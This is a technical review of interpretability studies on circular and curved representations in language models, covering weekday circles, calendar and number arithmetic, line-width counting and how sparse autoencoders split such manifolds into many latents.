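Sharp steps would matter less if ordinary text often put activations between the days. Time of day could plausibly do this, so Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock hours and all seven days. Like Engels and colleagues, they found that early times shifted activations towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But no clock time moved a day by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. On an evenly spaced circle, 24 hours would span about 51 degrees, so the largest shift corresponds to only about three hours.

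Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The time shifts follow the calendar, so they are probably more than noise, but their size is not evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

The model does store the time of day, but in a different direction from the weekday circle. The first principal component of these activations tracked the hour, and the second and third contained the weekday circle. When the activations were averaged by hour, 99.8% of the variation between the averages lay outside the weekday plane. In prompts that combine every hour with every day, the two variables come close to being separable under Engels and colleagues' definition.

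Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the small shift along the ring has any effect. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the model's average predicted hour from 625 ways of writing a clock time. Moving the weekday token up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size had about as little effect. An equally large change off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

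This is the best evidence against interpreting the ring as time. The off-ring result shows that the method can detect a change in the predicted hour. The test covered every layer from 2 to 28, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of an early layer.

### Uncertainty between two days

A point on the circle between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the pair of days, their order and the balance between them, and read the layer-28 activation at the final period.

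As the balance between the two days became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, and at an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to it than at full certainty. For pairs of days two apart, the typical distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, but the typical angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once a prompt favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke instead.

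Averaging the vectors for two days would also move the activation inwards, since a straight line between two points on a circle passes inside it. But an even average would have an angle halfway between the days, and most of these activations had angles close to one day or the other. Five other ways of phrasing the uncertainty, including stated percentages, gave the same pattern.

The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, where it matters most, because their two spokes are too close for the groups to separate cleanly. The final period is also a poor place to measure the ring, because in ordinary web text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens.

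Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to add larger numbers of days, which made it less certain, the average activations for each correct answer formed concentric circles, with a separate dimension for uncertainty. However, averaging would hide any individual activations that fell between days.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Other kinds of context might fill the arcs, so Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first sight the arcs appear far from empty, because activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

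To find the source of the spread, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven activations. The typical spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven separate clusters. Most of the original spread had come from context that shifted all seven days together. Context that pushes "Monday" to where "Tuesday" usually lies also pushes "Tuesday" farther along, so an activation's raw position in the plane doesn't identify an intermediate day.

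If a context rotated all seven days by the same angle, their average would not move, so subtracting it would leave the rotation visible. Even if such rotations caused all of the remaining spread of 0.23 radii, the typical angle would be about 13 degrees, which is half the angle from a day to the midpoint between it and the next day.

The word "weekend", which these experiments did not include, is still the clearest natural example of a token between two days. Its position between Saturday and Sunday makes sense, but one extra word looks more like an eighth label than evidence of a continuous scale.

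### How far the discrete reading goes

The seven-part sensitivity pattern could come partly from the output vocabulary, because there are exactly seven day names to predict. Gupta and colleagues made this less likely by choosing sentences in which weekday tokens held 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. When they also removed the 14 main weekday tokens from the output and recomputed the probabilities, the signal became much weaker but kept its seven peaks. The tokens with the clearest seven-part pattern were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no closer to those of weekday names than the vectors of random tokens were. Weekday outputs therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

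The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. The arcs' high sensitivity may also reflect how the researchers fitted the curve, which may not follow the model's own path from Monday to Tuesday.

Even so, the tests of time, uncertainty and ordinary text don't depend on the sensitivity map, and they all support the same description. For the three models and the kinds of input tested so far, seven states in calendar order describe weekdays better than a continuous ring does. This weakens one argument for treating weekdays as a single feature. It also makes an SAE with one latent per day less misleading, since the latents would cover every value, though they wouldn't show which days are neighbours. The finding doesn't make the circle spurious, and a model could still do calendar arithmetic with seven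 fixed points.

### Color, age and temperature

Continuity is hard to establish for weekdays because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues left color and other continuous variables for future work. Other researchers have tested parts of the two requirements on such variables, but they have not mapped sensitivity in the same way.

Bhalla and colleagues studied how layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B represents 150 temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit, 99 ages and about 900 colors given as hex codes. Intermediate values are easy to choose for all three kinds of input. The temperatures and ages formed lines, and the colors formed a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness.

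They then divided each variable into between five and ten ranges and steered from one range's average to the next. The model's word choices changed smoothly, for temperature from terms such as "freezing" and "cold" towards "warm" and "hot". About a dozen layers after layer 19 could sharpen the response, so this is better evidence than smoothness at layer 28. But the path passes through known averages, as it does for weekdays, and smooth changes in a few broad words can't show whether the model distinguishes 71 degrees from 72.

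Ages are also discrete tokens, since Llama 3 models have a separate token for every whole number up to 999. Steering at layer 2 might therefore reveal one stable region for each age, even if later layers represent age as a quantity. A fairer test would use phrases such as "thirty-seven and a half" and check whether their representations fall between those of the whole numbers and change the model's predictions accordingly.

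In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of tokens by studying a value that the prompt never states. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution, and its activations lay along a curve that followed the mean. Activations for prompts with a mean of 350 fell between those for means of 300 and 400, which meets the requirement for natural intermediate inputs.

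Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes for particular means and found that interpolating between two probes gave a vector similar to the probe trained for a mean between them. They argue that probes for unrelated categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, would not behave this way. But this test can't distinguish a continuous variable from an ordered set of states, because seven evenly spaced weekdays would also pass it, with Tuesday's direction halfway between Monday's and Wednesday's.

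Steering gave more useful evidence. Moving activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve moved the mean while keeping the spread much closer to its original value. A prediction concentrated around 500 is a true intermediate value rather than a mixture of 300 and 700. But the steering was applied at the last layer, so the concern about depth applies here too.

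Images can vary continuously, so they are a natural place to look for continuous variables. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) used a sequence of 11 images that changed from yellow through orange to red. The image representations passed to the language part of a vision-language model moved gradually from one color direction to the other, without collapsing into the separate categories of color words. Because these representations are the language part's input, they can't show whether its later layers sort them into categories.

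Wurgaft and colleagues provide the clearest example of both requirements, though in a small video model rather than a language model. They trained the model to predict frames from a game where a car drives through a valley. The car passes through every position in ordinary play, so intermediate activations occur naturally. Steering along the curve of positions produced images of the car moving smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced images where the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous.

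None of these studies combined early steering with a sensitivity map, so the weekday experiment still lacks a comparison with a variable known to be continuous. Temperature or color would be a good choice. If equal steering increments at an early layer had even effects for that variable, the seven sharp steps in the weekday experiment would be evidence about weekdays in particular. If the same sharp steps appeared, the weekday result might only reflect how a deep network responds to any change near its input.

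## Whether models compute with circles and curves

To find which day is two days after Monday, a model could do the arithmetic on the weekday circle, starting at Monday and turning two sevenths of the way round to reach Wednesday. Or it could use the circle only to identify Monday, then work out the answer by some other method. Moving the stored position from Monday to Friday will change the answer in both cases, so it is much easier to show that a model reads the circle than that it rotates around it.

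Rotation has a definite mathematical form. Suppose the day is stored at angle $\theta_a$ and the number of days to add is stored at angle $\theta_b$. The coordinates of the answer are then

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Every term multiplies a coordinate of the day by a coordinate of the offset. Adding the two vectors doesn't produce these products, so some part of the network has to compute or approximate them. Researchers first proposed this "clock" algorithm for small transformers trained only on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number. An alternative "pizza" algorithm also starts from circles but combines them differently.

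### Patching the starting day

Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining seven starting days with offsets of one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and the version for months has 144. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month above all the others.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
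|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 cannot do the task even though it has both circles.

The researchers then patched the two larger models at the token that names the starting day or month. For weekdays, the method has three steps:

1. Collect the activations at one layer for all the prompts and find their top five principal components. Let $W$ be the matrix that projects an activation onto those components.
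2. Fit a "circular probe", a matrix $P$ that maps the five components to two numbers. Least squares brings $PWx$ as close as possible to $\text{circle}(\alpha) = (\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$, where $\alpha$ is the number of the starting day.
3. To change the day to $\alpha'$, replace the activation with

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^{T}P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts, and $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which turns a point on the plane back into five components. (The formula printed in the paper omits $PW$ before the last $\bar{x}$, which leaves a subtraction between vectors of different sizes.)

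Applying the probe to $x^*$ gives exactly $\text{circle}(\alpha')$. The rest of the activation is an average that doesn't depend on the prompt, so the two circle coordinates are the only information left at that token about the starting day. The method is also strict because it uses only the new day's label, not an activation from a prompt containing that day.

Engels and colleagues measured success by the score for the original answer minus the score for the new one, averaged over 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches. In early layers, setting the two coordinates had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, and the match was closest for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

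The circular patch also usually did better than replacing all five principal components. This comparison is less informative because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still encode the old day.

Patching also worked in the plane found by clustering SAE latents. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave a score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted to the task (more negative means a stronger effect). When reused at layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the task probe gave 0.03. The SAE plane is therefore not just a product of fitting a circle to 49 prompts.

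These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the starting day from the plane. They don't show how the model adds the offset, because a model that converted Monday's position to the number 1 would pass the same test. They also don't show that calendar order matters, since no baseline was a circle with the days scrambled.

The evidence for rotation is less direct. At layer 25 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the final token and subtracted everything a regression could predict from the starting day alone or the offset alone. The remainder formed a clear circle, arranged by the correct answer. They suggested that the model might be using a clock or pizza algorithm. But a model could also find the answer in some other way and then represent it on a circle.

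### Six plus August makes fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition for these questions. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They compared questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock with plain sums such as "6+8=". To locate the calculation, they used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small subspace so that copying its contents from one prompt to another changes the answer in a chosen way. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

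At the final token, the important change happened in the layer 18 MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Just before it, eight-dimensional subspaces for the starting month and the offset passed the copying test 93% and 98% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while copying the answer now worked 85% of the time. The same change happened in the same place for weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the two inputs to a plain sum were harder to separate, with success rates just above 60%.

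The model could still use different methods in the same location, so Feucht and colleagues also copied activations between tasks. When they copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

Copying in the other direction gave the best evidence against rotation around the month circle. After a patch from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to output 14. Across all such patches, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. It also output different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, which both mean September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The model therefore still has the full sum at layer 18.

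This was true even of many questions that the model got wrong. For questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of attempts. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Circular probes found the starting month's circle at its own token across the layers, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25. This also fits the idea that the model adds first and converts the sum to a month later. However, the probes searched only the top five principal components, and in Mistral the answer's circle became visible only after Engels and colleagues had subtracted other information. The probes could therefore have missed a circle at layer 18, a weakness that the patching between tasks doesn't have.

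The model's errors give weaker support. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so questions that cross the end of the year should be no harder if the model uses rotation. Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68% for sums up to 24 and 31% for sums up to 36. However, in the experiment by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right, even though 78 of the 144 cross the end of the year. So the errors may depend on the prompt or the version of the model.

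The account works less well for weekdays. To predict the results of copying between tasks, Feucht and colleagues had to assign Monday the number 5. In a different steering experiment, the best numbering put Saturday at 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose these numberings after seeing how the model behaved, and they acknowledge that they don't understand how it numbers the days. The months, which follow their usual numbers, provide much better evidence.

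The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how 14 becomes February. The model could still use the month circle to identify August before converting it to 8, and to represent February after the calculation. That would fit the patching results of Engels and colleagues, though they studied different models.

### The circles used for addition

The addition itself also appears to use circles. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to recover $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$, where $n$ is the sum and the period $T$ is the number of steps in one full turn. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and also recovered circles of the same kind in the calendar and clock questions. The multidimensional features used in the calculation therefore seem to be several circles of numbers rather than one circle of months.

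On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 6 is at 216 degrees and August, as month 8, is at 288 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the position of 4. On the circle with period 5, each unit is 72 degrees, and the two angles add up to the same direction as 288 degrees, again the position of 4. The circle with period 2 shows only that the sum is even.

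These three circles can determine only the last digit of the sum, because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10. The model needs longer periods, or some other signal, to distinguish 14 from 4. Even all six periods together cannot distinguish 14 from 114, because they all divide 100. This would explain why patches sometimes produced the right sum plus 100. Feucht and colleagues similarly suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it answers calendar questions.

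To test whether the circles affect the answer, the researchers steered them towards a chosen sum. On average, this moved the model's answer to the matching month. But they had to make each circle's radius ten times its original size, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". So the circles influence the answer, but at their normal size they may not determine it on their own.

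Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, that appear to do much of the addition. They chose the neurons whose output vectors lay largely within the answer subspace for plain sums, using a cut-off set by eye. The same cut-off selected smaller subsets of the 28 for months and weekdays. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent with either the 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP turned off.

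| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets up to 7 | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months, offsets up to 12 | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours, offsets up to 24 | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes. But accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer.

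The neurons fall into groups, each of which responds to the sum with a particular period and writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Turning off only those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies its gate activation by its up activation. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one activation depended mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the offset. The neuron's output is then a product of the two inputs, as the formulas for rotation require. Llama 3.1 8B may therefore rotate around circles of numbers. The evidence is incomplete. For plain sums, each activation mixed both inputs. Feucht and colleagues also showed that the outputs of each group add up to a vector at the right angle, but did not derive the angle formulas from the weights.

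### The number helix

Earlier evidence for these circles came from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^{T}$$

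with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which they fitted by regression, gives each of the nine terms a direction in activation space. As $a$ increases, the activation moves along a line while turning around four circles, so they call the shape a generalized helix.

To test it, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation for that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how far the score for the right answer rose. These are the results at the best layer for each method:

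| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in $a$ | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. This control, which the weekday experiment lacked, supports the particular shape rather than just the subspace it lies in. The helix does not fully describe numbers, though, since principal components did better on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

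Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

They have causal evidence for the input and output of this process. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the final token's activation better than 27 principal components did. They also fitted periodic formulas to the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons. When they patched in the fitted values and held all other neurons at their averages, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values patched in.

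Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication that would turn the helices for 38 and 25 into the helix for 63, so this step is still a hypothesis. They also found weaker evidence of a helix for the sum in Llama 3.1 8B, and suspect that this model uses additional methods because its MLP design is different. The product neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama 3.1 8B are plausibly part of the missing step, at least for calendar questions.

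Circles may also make addition more accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, then added numbers using their positions on that line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. An $R^2$ of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for numbers from 0 to 99, and rounding to the right whole number requires an error below 0.5. On a circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit can be read correctly despite a fairly large error in angle.

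GPT-J's mistakes fit this explanation. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. A model would tend to make these errors if it got the last digit from circles with short periods and computed the tens less reliably. The errors were no more common when adding the last digits required a carry, so Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute them to the step that converts the helix into an answer.

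### Comparing two curves with an attention head

The character-counting study by Gurnee and colleagues gives the most complete account of a model calculating with a curve. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict whether the next word will fit. It represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position on one curve, and the line width, which it stores at earlier newline tokens, as a position on another. An attention head then compares the count with the width.

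An attention head decides where to look by computing a dot product, $(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y)$, between the current activation $x$ and an earlier activation $y$. Suppose for simplicity that both curves are circles with an angle of $\varphi$ per character, and that $W_Q$ rotates the current count $i$ forwards by $\epsilon$ characters. The score for a line width of $k$ is then

$$\cos\big(\varphi\,(i+\epsilon-k)\big)$$

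The attention score is highest when $k = i + \epsilon$, so the head attends most strongly to the newline when $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored each quantity along one line, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, so it would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

The real curves bend through six dimensions, but a similar rotation is possible. If a curve is made of pairs of sine and cosine waves, rotating each pair by the right angle moves every point along the curve. For most bent curves, no linear map can do this. The model's count curve is close to this form, since sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

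Gurnee and colleagues found this shift in the model's weights. They trained probes for each character count and line width, then passed the probe vectors through $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Each count matched the equal width before this transformation and a slightly larger width after it. A random head in the same layer did not align the two curves this way. This evidence is more direct than the evidence that models add numbers by rotation, because we know exactly how a head combines its two inputs and no multiplication step remains to be found.

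A single head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Their combined output separates the distances that each head alone does not. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without a break about 91% of the time.

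Two interventions confirmed that the model uses the count. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was limited to those six dimensions. Like the weekday patching, these tests show that later layers use the representation, but the evidence that an attention head slides one curve along the other comes mainly from the weights.

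Another experiment tested how the model measures lines. Some attention heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to code. The researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the probability the model gave to a newline, previously 79%, fell sharply. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to disrupt it more.

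The model also builds the count curve from simpler parts. Five important heads in the first layer each write almost along a straight line. The curve appears only when their outputs are added, so an analyst who examined one head at a time could easily miss it. These five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that SAEs trained on open models also have latents that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, and that automatically generated descriptions of these latents often miss their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude, where dozens of latents looked vaguely related to newlines until the team tested them on text with controlled line widths. They still needed these latents to find the mechanism.

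## How sparse autoencoders break up a manifold

An SAE can reconstruct a circle by combining a few directions, but sparsity usually favours learning many directions and activating only the one nearest to each point. This spreads a single variable over many latents, which researchers call feature splitting.

### Covering a circle

If a dictionary has $N$ evenly spaced directions in the plane of a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active, the best choice for each point on the circle is the nearest direction. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best latent value is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves an error of length $\sin\varphi$. The error is largest halfway between two adjacent directions, where it is $\sin(\pi/N)$. This is 0.43 for seven directions and about 0.1 for 32, and reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 300.

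With two active latents, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them. The last column of the table gives the sum of the latent values for this kind of exact reconstruction, averaged over the circle.

| Directions | Worst error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Sum of latent values, up to two active |
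|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.293 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 1.07 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Under an L0 penalty, a code with three directions and two active latents has a loss of $2\lambda$. A code with seven directions and one active latent has a loss of $\lambda + 0.064$, which is lower whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.064. With 32 directions, the one-latent code has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.003. For any positive $\lambda$, a one-latent code with enough directions has a lower loss than the exact three-direction code.

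An L1 penalty increases with the sum in the last column, so extra directions also reduce it, even when two latents stay active. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but any latent it uses for the circle is unavailable for the other features in the same activation.

This pressure depends on data lying along the arcs. If the data contain only seven fixed points, one for each day of the week, then seven latents pointing at them can reconstruct every point with one latent active. An eighth latent pointing between two days would have no data to reconstruct. The evidence that days of the week behave as seven separate states therefore suggests that an SAE should split them into no more than seven latents, while a continuous variable such as temperature has no such limit.

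Features with more dimensions can need far more latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a lower bound for a feature that fills a sphere, or a patch of one, of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions. If at most $k$ latents may be active and the error must stay below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}, \qquad k < d$$

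where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For an eight-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies this bound by 128. With four active latents it only doubles the bound. With eight active latents that can take either sign, eight directions are enough for zero error.

The same paper shows why training an L1 SAE would add latents to a compact solution. Suppose two perpendicular latents together represent a circle. On a point at 45 degrees to both, the penalty shrinks each latent by the same amount $s$, leaving an error of length $1.41s$. A third latent pointing straight at that point would leave an error of only $s$ and have a smaller penalty. Adding it lowers the loss, and the same argument applies to the remaining gaps. However, the proof considers one feature of fixed strength and assumes spare latents, which in a real SAE could represent something else.

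### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give names to the possible outcomes. Let $k$ be the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains a manifold. An SAE achieves subspace capture if one fixed group $G$ of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point $x$ on the manifold to within a small error:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The latents in $G$ then work like coordinate axes. In tiling, each latent is active on its own region of the manifold, so the active latent changes as you move along it. Bhalla and colleagues call this clean form "shattering" and use "tiling" more broadly. In dilution, several latents are active at every point and their regions overlap heavily, but no group of $k$ latents accounts for the whole manifold.

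Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture is possible:

1. The manifold lies in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace, which may be shifted away from the origin.
2. The dictionary contains $k$ latents whose directions span that subspace exactly.
3. All directions in the dictionary are sufficiently different, with $|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \mu$ for every pair and $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$.
4. The SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

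A sparse decoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ if a step-by-step search, instead of the SAE's single-pass encoder, chooses the active latents for each point.

The third condition is demanding. For $k = 6$, the dimension of the character-count subspace in Claude 3.5 Haiku, no two directions in the dictionary may have a similarity above 0.09. The theorem also does not account for the constraint that latent values can't be negative. If a circle is centred on the point where all latents are zero, an SAE needs at least three directions in the circle's plane, and any three include two with a similarity of at least 0.5 in absolute value. This exceeds the limit of one third for $k = 2$, so the SAE cannot meet the third condition.

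The weekday cone is easier to reconstruct because all its points share a component along one direction. Three perpendicular latents arranged around the cone can reconstruct all of it if the ring's radius is less than about 0.71 times the shared component. In principle, then, a sparse autoencoder can capture weekdays compactly. But the theorem assumes that the right latents are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show whether training would find them.

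### Tests on known shapes

To see which outcome SAEs reach, Bhalla and colleagues first built synthetic data from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed the resulting 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

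They measured how well the SAEs captured each manifold by choosing the few decoder directions that best spanned it, switching off all other latents, and comparing the result with the manifold's true contribution. With very few active latents, the SAEs split manifolds across unrelated groups of latents. With an intermediate number, compact groups captured the manifolds, and with many, the SAEs diluted them.

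The best number of active latents is less clear, because the capture score peaked near four but groups of latents separated most cleanly at about 8 to 16. The higher range makes more geometric sense, since four latents can't span the 10 to 11 dimensions that four of these manifolds need on average.

The test was also easier than a language model in one respect, because the manifolds didn't have to share dimensions. The 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions in total, and 128 were available.

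### Dilution in Llama

For a realistic test, the team trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. They compared L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens while fixing the average, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must also reconstruct well. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The team analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

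The researchers found no compact capture. On average, reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond each manifold's dimension. Individual latents covered limited, overlapping stretches of a manifold. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the decade and others responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives an example from temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the manifold, and another for extreme heat is active at the other. An analyst who read the two labels separately would have little reason to connect them.

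The SAE's output preserves the geometry, even though no single latent shows it. Goodfire later described SAEs as fragmenting manifolds rather than losing them, and proposed an architecture that learns blocks of directions instead of single directions.

Some of the apparent dilution may come from the test, because nobody knows a manifold's true contribution to a real activation. The weekday prompts also varied the clock time, which Gupta and colleagues found mostly outside the weekday plane. An SAE would need extra latents for the time even if it had captured the days perfectly. Years raise a similar problem, since a number's decade and last digit might be separate features. These problems make it hard to say how diluted each manifold is, but they don't explain why so many latents are active on only part of a range.

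*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* claims to explain this result with its proof about the L1 penalty, but the explanation is incomplete. The proof leads to tiling by many narrow latents, whereas the latents in the Llama SAEs overlapped broadly. Bhalla and colleagues also found fragmented manifolds in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

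To find the latents that share a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues' Ising model reduces each latent to $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not. It then fits

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ sets the base rate of latent $i$, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other after controlling for all the others. If latents for snow and skiing are active together only because both tend to be active with a latent for winter, they will be correlated, but their coupling will be zero.

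The three outcomes differ in the signs of their couplings, which are mostly positive for a captured manifold, mostly negative for a tiled one, and mixed under dilution. After grouping the latents, the researchers check whether each group's activity is low-dimensional. They concede that dilution, the outcome they found in Llama, produces the least distinct groups.

Decoder similarity can miss a manifold because it measures where latents point, not when they are active. Latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular, with a similarity of zero, and two latents that cover opposite sides of a circle have a similarity of −1. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how closely latents are related, using the top three latents each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three manifolds clearly, while decoder similarity and the correlation between activation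 sizes did not.

The test used only nine latents, and their selection may have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. The team's usual procedure picks each new latent to explain what the earlier ones don't, so it tends to avoid latents that point the same way. Engels and colleagues' clustering could also have connected distant latents through intermediate latents that a set of three leaves out. A much simpler measure, how often one latent is active when the other is, worked about as well as the Ising model.

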